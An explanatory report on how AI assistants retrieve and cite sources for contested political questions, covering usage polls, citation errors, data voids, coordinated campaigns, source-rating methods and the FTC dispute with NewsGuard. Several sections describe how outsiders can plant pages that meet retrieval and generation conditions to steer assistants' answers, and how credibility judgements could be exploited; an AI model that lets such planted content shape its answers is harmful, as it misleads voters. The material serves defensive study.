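# How AI assistants source answers to contested political questions, and how they can resist coordinated manipulation

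## From a political question to a sourced answer

AI assistants are chatbots and search features that write answers with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. Many of the political questions people ask them are contested, meaning that organised political sides dispute the facts, the values or both. Most assistants can search the web while preparing an answer, so anyone who publishes a web page can try to influence what they read.

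### How many people ask

Estimates of how many Americans ask AI assistants about elections range from 8% to about 40%, and much of the gap probably comes from what the pollsters asked. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports the low figure from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults on October 12–18, 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. It counts people who said they were using chatbots for information about those elections. Eight percent of American adults is about 20 million people. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in the Washington Post investigation *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, cite the high figure from a recent National Conference on Citizenship survey. It counts Americans who reported having used AI at some point to find information about elections, which covers any past election and possibly any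 AI tool, including the summaries above search results.

Other polls' results are roughly what their wording would suggest. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so at most about 44% do so even occasionally. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of respondents in a May 2026 survey, weighted to registered voters, planned to seek political information from chatbots.

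Pew also asked the 8% who use chatbots for election information what they wanted to know. FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked claims they had seen or heard elsewhere, and 65% had asked about candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, and the same share wanted practical information such as polling locations. These percentages come from only 427 respondents, so the margin of error is 5.7 percentage points either way. The 71% still matters because it means that many of these users treat the assistant as a judge of claims they have already encountered.

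Far more people see AI answers than ask for them. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. In a survey by AP-NORC (2026), daily use of AI-powered search results rose from 7% of adults in 2024 to 15% in 2026, while daily use of chatbots rose from 6% to 11%. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

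### One question, followed through

Suppose a voter asks, "Did Dana Keller vote to cut money for rural hospitals?" Keller is an invented state legislator running for the state senate.

In a chatbot, the language model usually determines whether to search by producing either an answer or a search request. If it answers without searching, everything it writes about Keller comes from its training. An AI summary on a search page always starts from search results.

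If the assistant does search, it seldom sends the voter's sentence to the search engine as typed. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026), a study of how GPT-5, Claude and Gemini answer questions about political parties, sets out the stages. The model first turns the question into several queries. For Keller, these might be "Keller rural hospital funding vote", "Keller voting record health care" and the name of a budget bill. The search engine returns a ranked list for each query, and the assistant typically takes only the top few results. It then extracts and summarises their content, and the model writes its answer from the summaries.

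Citations are attached to individual sentences of an answer. In Mochizuki and Noguchi's notation, *S* is the set of pages the search returned, and each sentence *l*ᵢ of the answer has its own set of citations *C*ᵢ, a subset of *S* that can be empty. A paragraph about Keller with four links may therefore contain a sentence that cites no page, and a reader who sees the links on either side can easily miss this.

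An outsider's page can affect the answer only if it ranks high enough for the assistant to retrieve it and the model then uses it in what it writes. Mochizuki and Noguchi call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They apply them to malicious pages, but an honest local newspaper's page has to meet them too. A defence can work on either condition. The table follows the Keller question through each stage and shows who can affect that stage.

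| Stage | What an outsider can supply | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training, months earlier | Web pages that end up in the training data | Which text goes in, and how the model learns to handle political topics |
| Decision to search | Nothing directly | When the assistant must search, and when it should send the voter to an official site |
| Queries | Nothing directly, though a slogan the voter has picked up can pass into the query | The number of queries and their wording |
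| Ranked results | Pages built to rank well | The choice of search engine, lists of preferred or blocked sites, and source ratings (scores for a publisher's reliability) |
| Page text | Everything on the page | How many pages the model reads, and whether it compares them |
| Answer and citations | Only what has come through from earlier stages | How the answer handles disagreement, and how clearly it shows its sources |

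Developers already act at several of these points. OpenAI and Anthropic both partner with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information, and Anthropic says its partnership brings state-specific information directly into Claude's conversations. Google told Schaul and Duncan that its systems automatically check generated claims against trusted data. Amazon paused its assistant Alexa's ability to make voter guides after the two reporters presented their findings. Outsiders have little means of checking how these measures work inside the products. The behavioural researcher Rafael Batista pointed out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models choose sources.

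### Training, retrieval and the limits of a citation

Answers from training and answers from retrieval can look identical, but they go wrong in different ways. During training, the model adjusts billions of internal numbers to fit the text it processes, and its answers about Keller draw on whatever trace that text left. The trace isn't linked to a source page, stops at the date when the developer collected the data, and may be very faint for a state legislator. With retrieval, the model uses the text of actual pages as it writes, so the answer can be current and cite its sources, but a page that somebody published only hours earlier can also shape it.

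In most answers with citations, the model fills gaps between the pages it retrieved with what it learned in training. One of Schaul and Duncan's examples may show this. Google's AI Mode placed a Maryland address in the wrong congressional district, then described Representative Steny Hoyer as facing a Republican challenger there, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. The error about Hoyer could have come from older training data or an outdated web page, and a voter reading the answer has no way to tell which.

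An assistant can retrieve information from a curated corpus, which is a fixed collection of vetted documents, or from the open web, where it can read any page that a search engine has indexed. Mochizuki and Noguchi argue that the choice between them changes the security problem. The keeper of a curated corpus tries to keep false documents out, but the open web already contains them, so an assistant searching it has to avoid retrieving them.

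An answer can accurately cite a real page and still be wrong. Schaul and Duncan asked six assistants to make voter guides for addresses in every US county, more than 3,000 guides in all. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district, repeating an error on the website it cited, myvotega.com. The link worked, and the page contained what the answer attributed to it. Researchers who study citations have mostly measured how faithfully an answer reflects the cited page, and the Burke County answer would do well on that measure.

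An answer can also be wrong when the page it cites is accurate. Keller's official voting record might show that she voted for an amendment delaying a payment to hospitals, and an answer could cite that record for the statement that she voted to cut their funding. This is a failure of citation support, meaning that the cited page does not back the sentence that cites it. Claude may have made a similar error when it listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as opponents for a US Senate seat in Wyoming. Both are real candidates, but for state treasurer and state superintendent of public instruction, so Claude could have misread an accurate page.

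An answer can also mislead without containing a false sentence. If the pages that rank highest for Keller's name all come from her opponent's supporters, an assistant can summarise each correctly and still give the voter a lopsided account of her record. Checking each link would not reveal this, because the problem lies in the pages the search left out.

### Three kinds of political question

What counts as a good source depends on what the voter wants to know. Questions of settled procedure, such as where to vote or when a ballot is due, have one correct answer for each voter, and a public authority decides it. They don't meet the definition of a contested question, but people ask them constantly. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) gives typical examples: "Am I registered? Where do I vote? What ID do I need?" The right source is the election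 office responsible for the voter's address. Finding it can be hard because deadlines, mail ballot rules and polling places in the United States differ by state, county and even precinct, according to States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*. When States United put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI, the two connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time, according to its release, *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*.

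The Post also found that the guides failed to name the voter's congressional district 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Nobody disputes which district an address is in, so these errors give a rough idea of how often assistants fail even when a question isn't politically contested.

A disputed fact also has a true answer, but organised sides contradict each other about it. When a building is bombed during a war, for example, each army's press office is an official source with a reason to blame the other side, so the rule that works for polling places fails. An assistant needs evidence from people who do not depend on either army, such as investigators who examined the weapon fragments or analysts with satellite images. It also needs the date of each account, since early accounts often change. If there is still little evidence, the assistant should report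 who claims what and leave the question open.

No source can settle a dispute about values. Whether a tax is fair depends partly on facts that official statistics may supply, such as how much of it each income group pays. It also depends on what fairness requires, which people dispute even when they agree on every figure. An assistant can set out the main positions from the writings of people who hold them. If it finds forty pages against the tax and five in favour, the difference reflects who publishes and is not evidence about whether the tax is fair.

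In NPR's report, Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot would not tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. This leaves the value judgement to the voter, although Batista worries that a chatbot may select material that reinforces the user's existing leanings. In Verasight's poll, 63% of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide on a candidate.

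Political questions often mix facts, disputed descriptions and value judgments. The legislature's roll call shows whether Keller voted for the budget bill. Whether the bill "cut" hospital money may be in dispute, for instance if it raised hospital funding by less than inflation. Whether she was right to support it is a question of value. An assistant that cites the roll call for all three makes a partisan description look like part of the official record.

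### Data voids and coordinated campaigns

People who work on elections often speak of information integrity, which means that people can find accurate information and tell who produced it. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* treats it as part of election integrity. Information integrity can fail even when nobody lies. For example, ChatGPT cited myvotega.com, which contained an error. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." He was surprised that ChatGPT had cited what he called "a small beta site," and he corrected the error.

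His site could matter so much because few others covered the same subject in a form that the assistant would pick up. A data void is a subject on which little reliable material exists, so searches return unreliable material. Data voids are likely in minor races, which get little news coverage, and several voters told NPR that they turn to chatbots for those races. Text that takes little effort to produce can fill the void. The Ballot Brief, which its owner produces largely with AI tools, was among the websites that assistants cited most in the Post's test. The founder says that it draws on official government sources.

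An assistant can leave a void unfilled. When Johnson asked about immigration, ChatGPT found detailed positions for one Senate candidate and much less for the other, Rachel Fetty Anderson. It explained that it had avoided "assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence". Johnson learned less than he wanted, but he did not get an invented position to base his vote on. Voids can also appear suddenly, as in the hours after a bombing, when people are searching for information before any investigator has reached the site. A rumour can create one too, if its wording is so unusual that only the people spreading it have used those words online. When someone asks an assistant to check the rumour, its search may then lead straight to those people's pages.

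In a coordinated campaign, one actor or group publishes material, often through many apparently separate outlets, to shift what others read or what assistants write. The Doppelganger operation was such a campaign, unlike Cronin's mistake. EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, reported that the operation involved more than 700 fake news websites, which copied the designs of real media. The number of sites can itself mislead an assistant. Ten outlets that agree about Keller look like ten sources, but if one office wrote the text for all of them, comparing them only makes the claim seem better supported. Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude from Doppelganger that checking a page's content is not enough, because a campaign can write its pages to pass the check. They therefore also look at the publisher and measure how hard it would be for an outsider to get a text onto its site, which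 they call the content-injection barrier.

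## Ways to judge whether a source is reliable

The content-injection barrier measures how hard it is for outsiders to publish on a site. A propaganda outlet that accepts no outside writers also has a high barrier, so developers and researchers need other evidence to judge what a site's own staff publish. They have tried expert reviews, editors' debates, audits, links between sites, facts that a program can check, and a language model's assessment of the page.

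Most of these methods are meant to measure a publisher's reliability, meaning how often its articles are accurate and what it does about errors. Political leaning is a separate property, since a magazine with strong left-wing views can have an excellent record on facts and a site with no visible politics can make up its stories. AllSides, which rates leaning, asks people from the left, centre and right to review the same content and balances the three groups when it averages their scores.

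Neither rating shows whether a particular article is true. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) point out in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that low-quality sites often reprint accurate articles from news agencies such as the Associated Press. If 95% of a newspaper's articles are accurate, a reader has good reason to trust the next one, but the rating doesn't help them find the inaccurate 5%.

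### Expert ratings of publishers

NewsGuard, a New York company, employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria, each worth a fixed number of points.

| What the site must do | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoid publishing a significant amount of false or badly misleading content | 22 |
| Gather and present information responsibly | 18 |
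| Correct its errors | 12.5 |
| Keep news and opinion apart, and disclose any point of view | 12.5 |
| Avoid deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclose its owners and funding | 7.5 |
| Label advertising | 7.5 |
| Name the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Name its writers, with contact details or biographies | 5 |

NewsGuard passes or fails a site on each criterion, so a site loses as many points for narrowly failing a criterion as for failing it badly. It describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable. Its analysts try to contact the publisher about any likely failure, and at least one senior editor and both chief executives review each rating before publication.

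A site's total score can hide a serious failing. NewsGuard treats failing the falsehood criterion as a reason to fail a site on responsible reporting too. A site that failed only those two criteria would score 60 out of 100, which puts it in the band "Credible with Exceptions". A developer who accepted every site scoring at least 60 would include it, so checking the individual criteria is safer.

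Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an American rating site that researchers use heavily, separates factual reporting from political bias. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, then score the publisher from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) in four categories:

factual score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

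In MBFC's own example, a publisher with scores of 4, 6, 7 and 6 gets a weighted total of 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which counts as "Mixed". The category with the most weight depends largely on outside fact-checkers, who can't cover every small publisher. A site they haven't checked keeps a clean record unless MBFC's own reviewers find false claims.

MBFC also publishes a credibility rating, which depends partly on political leaning. A "High" factual rating earns three points. A publisher in the "Least Biased" category gets three more, but one in the "Left" or "Right" category gets only one. Heavy traffic can add two points, and ten years of existence can add one. Two small, young sites with the same "High" factual rating can therefore score 6 points (high credibility) and 4 points (medium credibility) only because the second is in the "Left" or "Right" category. The factual rating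 is therefore the better measure of accuracy.

### How far the raters agree

Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 web domains in total. The sets included ratings from NewsGuard, MBFC, Ad Fontes Media and a group of professional fact-checkers. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. They then combined the ratings into a single scale, leaving out NewsGuard's at the company's request. This scale accounted for 68% of the variation in the data.

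Some of the weaker agreement comes from how the researchers handled the Iffy index, which lists only unreliable sites. They gave every site missing from the index a perfect score. As a result, whatdoesitmean.com scores 1.00 on the Iffy measure and 0.00 from the fact-checkers. An assistant that relies on a blocklist makes the same mistake if it treats every unlisted site as reliable.

Raters agree much more about which of two sites is more reliable than about where to draw the line between reliable and unreliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0.60 would exclude 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated and 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media rated, partly because the two rated different sites. Scores for a single publisher can also differ widely. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, gets 0.75 from MBFC, 0.60 from Ad Fontes Media and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. The raters agree about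 Reuters and Infowars, so a developer's choice of rater mostly affects how the partisan sites between them are treated.

Averaging several raters reduces the quirks of each one. It does nothing about a bias they all share, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Community lists and certification

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of "perennial sources", publications whose reliability they have debated repeatedly. The debates are public, and the editor who closes one is supposed to weigh the arguments instead of counting votes. The outcome is a label such as "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" or "deprecated". Editors should normally not cite a deprecated source at all. A label can apply to only part of a publisher's work. For example, editors have judged Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science while accepting its other reporting.

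That is more detailed than a single score for a whole domain, and anyone can read the reasons. But the editors are self-selected volunteers, so a committed faction can try to win a debate by turning up. They also discuss only sources that one person has wanted to cite and another has challenged, which leaves out most local news.

The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders started, certifies how a newsroom works. A publisher answers detailed questions about its ownership, funding, editorial independence and handling of errors, and publishes the answers. An independent auditor can then check them and issue a certificate. The auditor does not judge whether the articles are true or what politics they express, which makes the scheme easier to defend as neutral. It also means a certified newsroom can still get a story badly wrong. Since publishers have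 to apply, a small newsroom may lack a certificate only because it had no time or money for an audit.

### Links and checkable facts

Search engines have long used links as a sign of standing. In PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, a page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it:

*R*(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ *R*(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

Here *N* is the number of pages on the web, *d* is a constant usually set near 0.85, and the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*. Each of those pages divides its score equally among its *L*(*q*) outgoing links. TrustRank, a later variant, starts from a small group of sites that people have checked by hand and passes trust along links from those sites, so a cluster of spam sites that link only to one another gains little trust.

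The number of links to a source measures attention more than accuracy. People link to notorious hoaxes as well as to good investigations, and an established publisher keeps its existing links even after its standards fall.

Knowledge-Based Trust, which Dong and colleagues at Google proposed in 2015, ignores links and scores a site by the facts on it. A program extracts simple statements from the site's pages, each consisting of an item *d* (say, the year Dana Keller took office) and a value *v* (2019). If *F* is the set of statements that the program finds on site *w*, the site's accuracy *A* is the average probability that they are true:

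*A*(*w*) = (1/|*F*|) × Σ *P*(the true value of *d* is *v*)

The true values aren't known in advance, so the program estimates those probabilities from what all the sites state. A site that gives the value *v* adds ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*)) to the vote for *v*, where *A* is the site's accuracy and *n* is the number of plausible wrong values. More accurate sites therefore count for more. The program recalculates the probabilities from the accuracies and the accuracies from the probabilities until both settle. The full model also estimates how often the extraction program misread a page, so that those errors don't lower the site's estimated accuracy.

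Knowledge-Based Trust gives sharply different results from PageRank. Dong and colleagues found that 14 of 15 popular gossip sites ranked in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 ranked in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust.

Coordinated campaigns can exploit the voting rule because it treats sites as independent. With ten plausible wrong values, a site that is right 80% of the time has a vote of ln 40, or about 3.7. Two sites that are right only half the time have votes of ln 10 each, about 4.6 together, so they win. This is sensible if the two sites were written independently, because careless sites seldom give the same wrong answer by chance. If one office writes both, their agreement is worth no more than a single vote. The method also works only for statements with one checkable value, such as the year Keller took office. It cannot settle whether her budget vote was a betrayal of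 rural patients.

### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so language models are an appealing alternative. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 to label 2,302 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable, based on text from their homepages. The prompt did not define reliability.

The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rates unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rates reliable, and GPT-4o mini labelled 33% of those unreliable. Against MBFC's credibility ratings, the models matched more than 90% of the high and low ratings but disagreed on the medium ones. GPT-4o mini labelled 75% of the medium sites unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half. Since MBFC lowers ratings for political bias, some medium sites may be accurate and openly partisan, and neither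 "reliable" nor "unreliable" describes them well.

Among sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable, all three models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues also asked the models which words on each page had determined their verdict. For unreliable sites, "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were among the most common. For reliable ones, GPT-4o mini and Llama often gave "local news". The models seem to have relied on how a page sounds, since a homepage seldom shows whether the publisher corrects its mistakes. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to test for this political bias before using a model to screen sources.

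A publisher's name can also affect how credible a model rates a source. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that read both images and text have built-in credibility judgements about news outlets, and warns that someone could exploit these to make false content seem credible or to suppress true content. A look-alike news site, which poses as an independent outlet while serving a political interest, might benefit from borrowing a trusted name. The study covered only eight outlets, mostly in English.

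Researchers commonly test automated raters against human ratings, very often MBFC's. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026), for instance, offers MBFC labels for about 2,600 outlets as a common test set. MBFC cites a count of 372 scholarly papers that use or mention its work. A model can do well on such a test by reproducing MBFC's mistakes. *Brand-as-Memory* calls MBFC's ratings "contested and Anglophone-centric" and treats a match with them as agreement with one professional standard, which is a sensible way to read all of these results.

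### Rating the sources behind real answers

Two recent studies used such methods to score the pages that assistants cite. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, EACL 2026) tested assistants on 100 claims from fact-checking articles, 20 each on health, climate change, the Russia-Ukraine war, US politics and local matters. The researchers put each claim to the assistants in several wordings, some from a user who wanted to check it and some from a user who already believed it and wanted confirmation.

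The cited sites were scored mainly with factual ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). Some sites were instead scored by type, with government sites and research publications counted as credible and social media as mixed. The table gives the average share of credible and non-credible sources, the number of sources per conversation, and the share of conversations with at least one disinformation site.

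| Assistant | Credible | Non-credible | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

About 2% of GPT-5's sources were non-credible, but it cited 20 sources at a time, and roughly one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. When GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, 85.8% of its sources were credible and 0.4% were non-credible, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% when it did not.

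All four assistants cited a smaller share of credible sources on US politics than on health, but at most 1.3% of their sources on US politics were non-credible. The difference was mostly made up of sources rated in the middle of the credibility scale. The results were worse on the war in Ukraine, where 4.6% of GPT-4o's sources were non-credible. Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sources on the war across the four assistants and traced roughly three-quarters of them to Russian propaganda outlets.

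These figures probably overstate how reliably the assistants source their answers. Every claim came from an article that had already examined it, and about 89% of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 conversations cited at least one fact-checking site. No such article exists for a fresh rumour about a state legislator. The researchers also left unrated sites out of the calculation, which matters most for Qwen Chat, since it cited the largest share of them. They also counted government pages as credible even on the war in Ukraine, where governments are parties to the dispute.

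In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated individual pages. They ran 100 questions through 12 systems (eight language models, Google Search and three search tools built for AI) and collected 3,996 sources. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, disclosure of ownership, accountability of the author, authority of the domain and clarity of layout. The overall score, out of 100, gives extra weight to relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality.

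GPT-5 came first with 89.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast second with 83.4. The other ten scored between 78.3 and 81.8, with Google Search at 79.9 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro at 78.5. This nearly reverses the order in the EACL study, where Perplexity had the best sources and GPT-5 the lowest credible share. The studies used different questions and product versions, and *SourceBench* scores qualities that MBFC doesn't rate, such as whether a page answers the question. When someone claims that an assistant "uses the best sources," it helps to check which of these qualities were measured.

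Small gaps between scores in *SourceBench* call for caution. The paper compares the model's scores with those of two graduate students on only 45 pages. It reports that the errors stay within half a point, but its figures show an average error of 0.91 for freshness and 0.56 for relevance. One author, Yiying Zhang, is also affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

Good sources do not guarantee that an answer will acknowledge disagreement. Jin and colleagues separately measured how well each system's answers to debatable questions acknowledged the dispute. GPT-5, which had the best sources, scored 0.38, while Gemini 3 Flash, which had middling ones, scored 0.72.

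### A new local site, method by method

Suppose a site called the Tri-County Ledger (also invented) appears eight months before Keller's election. It has a clean design, named writers and stories about school boards and high-school football. In one version, a laid-off newspaper reporter runs it honestly. In the other, the campaign of Keller's opponent secretly pays for it. Every story is accurate, but all the political ones make Keller look bad.

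At first neither version has a NewsGuard rating, but that is little help in judging either one. Microsoft, which has built the ratings into a search tool for students, says unrated sites are not necessarily bad and have smaller audiences than most news sites. If NewsGuard reviewed the honest Ledger, the site could score 100. A site less than a year old can pass the corrections criterion without having published any corrections, as long as the analyst finds no clear falsehoods.

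The campaign's Ledger would fail on responsible reporting (18 points), undisclosed point of view (12.5), ownership (7.5) and conflicts of interest (5). That leaves it with 57 points, in the "Proceed with Caution" band, although none of its articles is false. But it gets this score only if the analyst finds out who pays for the site. If the site names a false owner and the analyst believes it, the Ledger loses points only for its slanted choice of stories and scores 87.5.

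On MBFC's credibility scale, the honest Ledger could earn three points for a high factual rating and three for lack of bias, but none for traffic or age. Six points is the minimum for high credibility, so even a slight political lean would reduce the Ledger's rating to medium. A large newspaper with the same record that was more than ten years old would have nine points. The campaign's version of the Ledger would have no failed fact checks either. Its hidden funding could lower its factual rating or put it in MBFC's "Questionable" category, which automatically means low credibility, but again only if a reviewer notices the funding.

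The remaining methods barely distinguish the two. Neither version appears on Wikipedia's list. The reporter may not be able to afford certification, and the campaign is unlikely to invite an auditor. Hardly any other sites link to either version, so both have a PageRank close to the minimum of (1 − *d*)/*N*. Knowledge-Based Trust can check few local facts, and the campaign's version would do well on those because its football scores and meeting dates are right. A language model reading either homepage would find local news and a calm tone.

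The two sites differ in who pays for them, and a rater may not finish investigating that until after the election. An assistant that excludes every unrated site keeps out the campaign's Ledger, but it also excludes the reporter's site.

### The charge of political bias

Critics of the raters, mostly American conservatives, argue that the ratings punish right-leaning publishers for their views. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) does give low credibility ratings to more right-leaning than left-leaning sources. MBFC's *About This Data* attributes this to which sites people submit for review, the growth of partisan disinformation networks and editorial positions that contradict established science. It says MBFC applies the same method to every source.

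NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and says, for example, that there is no liberal or conservative way to post corrections. That is a fair point about corrections, which account for 12.5 of the 100 points. The criteria on falsehood, responsible reporting and separating news from opinion account for 52.5 points and depend more on the analyst's judgement. As safeguards, NewsGuard asks publishers for comment, names the writers and editors behind each rating and publishes complaints.

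Counting low ratings on each political side can't show whether the raters are biased, because a real difference in accuracy would also produce an uneven count. A better test is to check whether the imbalance remains when different people rate the sites. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Mosleh and colleagues used ratings of news sites by politically balanced groups of ordinary people and by Republicans alone. Under both sets of ratings, conservative Twitter users shared more links to low-quality sites. Experts' politics therefore can't fully explain the imbalance, though this doesn't show that any particular rating is fair.

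### The US government's dispute with NewsGuard

In late 2024, Brendan Carr of the US Federal Communications Commission accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel", and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, wrote that it had led "collusive ad-boycotts". Ferguson then became FTC chairman, and on May 20, 2025, the agency demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including those on its methods, ratings and customers. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* covers the dispute from that demand onward.

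The FTC objects to what advertising agencies did with ratings. It alleges that, starting in 2018, competing agencies colluded on common "brand safety" standards aimed at "misinformation". A company may normally choose where to advertise, but an agreement among competitors to avoid certain publishers can break antitrust law. NewsGuard calls the investigation retaliation for its journalism, and sued in February 2026 with help from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). FIRE (2026) describes the ratings as journalism that the First Amendment protects.

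In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson answered that NewsGuard was one of many organisations to receive such a demand and had not changed what it published. By then, NewsGuard had handed over more than 41,000 pages, and it put its legal costs at over 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. The two positions are partly compatible. Ratings can be protected speech even if some advertising agencies broke the law in using them, and a regulator can have a legitimate antitrust case and still pursue a critic for the wrong reasons.

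In April 2026 the FTC settled with three agency groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and then withdrew its demand. NewsGuard responded that the settlement broadened the FTC's retaliation against it and added to the harm. The *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026), filed in a federal court in Texas, bars Dentsu for ten years from directing advertising based on views about the "veracity of news reporting" or on a third party's journalistic standards. An advertiser can still expressly ask for a list based on these criteria. Dentsu admitted no wrongdoing.

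The order covers the buying of advertising, so AI developers can still license ratings and use them in search. The order could still affect developers if it reduces the income that funds the ratings. NewsGuard asked for an injunction against the FTC, but Judge Dabney Friedrich refused because the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in early October 2026 a panel of the appeals court in Washington questioned its lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. That hearing is the latest reported step in the case.

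## Which sources assistants cite, and why

Assistants cite fewer pages than search engines list, and many of those pages come from sites the search engines don't list. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six assistants with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. An assistant's answer cited 4.3 pages on average, while a first page of search results listed 10.3. Of all the websites found, 38% appeared in both the assistants' citations and the search results, and 37% appeared only in the assistants' citations.

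News outlets receive a small share of these citations. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations from people's conversations with OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models between March and May 2025. Of these, 9% were to news outlets and 10% to social media. Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology and entertainment, so answers about politics may cite news more often.

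### How easily an outsider could publish on the cited sites

Mochizuki and Noguchi designed the content-injection barrier for questions about political parties. They sort every cited page into one of five groups.

| Group | Who runs the site | Who can publish there |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The party that the question is about | The party |
| Opponent | A rival party | The rival party |
| Low barrier | Social platforms and people with their own websites | Any user or site owner, with no editor |
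| Medium barrier | News media, companies and other organisations | Writers who get past an editor, though the organisation may have its own interests |
| High barrier | Governments and academic institutions | Authors whom the institution expects to be neutral |

The researchers first check each page's domain against a list of the party's official sites. Two AI models with web search then assign each remaining page to a type of publisher, using its address and the domain's registration record, and the researchers settle any disagreements. A look-alike news site belongs in the low-barrier group because its owner can publish anything, but a model that mistakes it for a real news outlet would put it with the news media. The groups are also coarse. Reuters and a two-person local site both count as medium barrier, and the researchers acknowledge that real barriers differ from one newspaper to another.

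In their study, published in August 2026, they asked three assistants 33 questions on 11 policy topics. The assistants ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each question about 13 parties, five American and eight Japanese, under three user profiles, which gave 3,861 answers. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are better evidence of how much assistants can differ than of how current ones compare. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with QueryLift, a company in Tokyo.

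GPT-5 relied mainly on the parties' own sites, which received 67.2% of its citations for American parties and 83.1% for Japanese ones. Low-barrier sites received at most 0.1% of its citations in either country, but 12.9% of Gemini's in the United States and 17.2% in Japan, so outsiders had many more ways to get their text into Gemini's answers. Claude cited more medium-barrier sources than the others (59.3% in the United States), and party-owned sites received 16.5% of its American citations and 53.7% of its Japanese ones. These figures measure only the opportunity for manipulation, because the researchers did not plant any pages or look for false ones among the citations.

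Outsiders cannot publish on a party's own site, but the party has an obvious interest in what appears there. The site is the natural source for the party's position on trade, and a poor one for whether its trade policy worked. Mochizuki and Noguchi make a similar point and do not recommend that assistants cite as many party pages as possible.

The assistants cited party-owned sites much less often when the question was about the party in power, which in the United States was the Republican Party.

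| Assistant | Party-owned share, Republican questions | Party-owned share, opposition questions | Medium-barrier share, Republican questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 86.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude | 0.9% | 21.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini | 0.9% | 19.8% | 58.5% |

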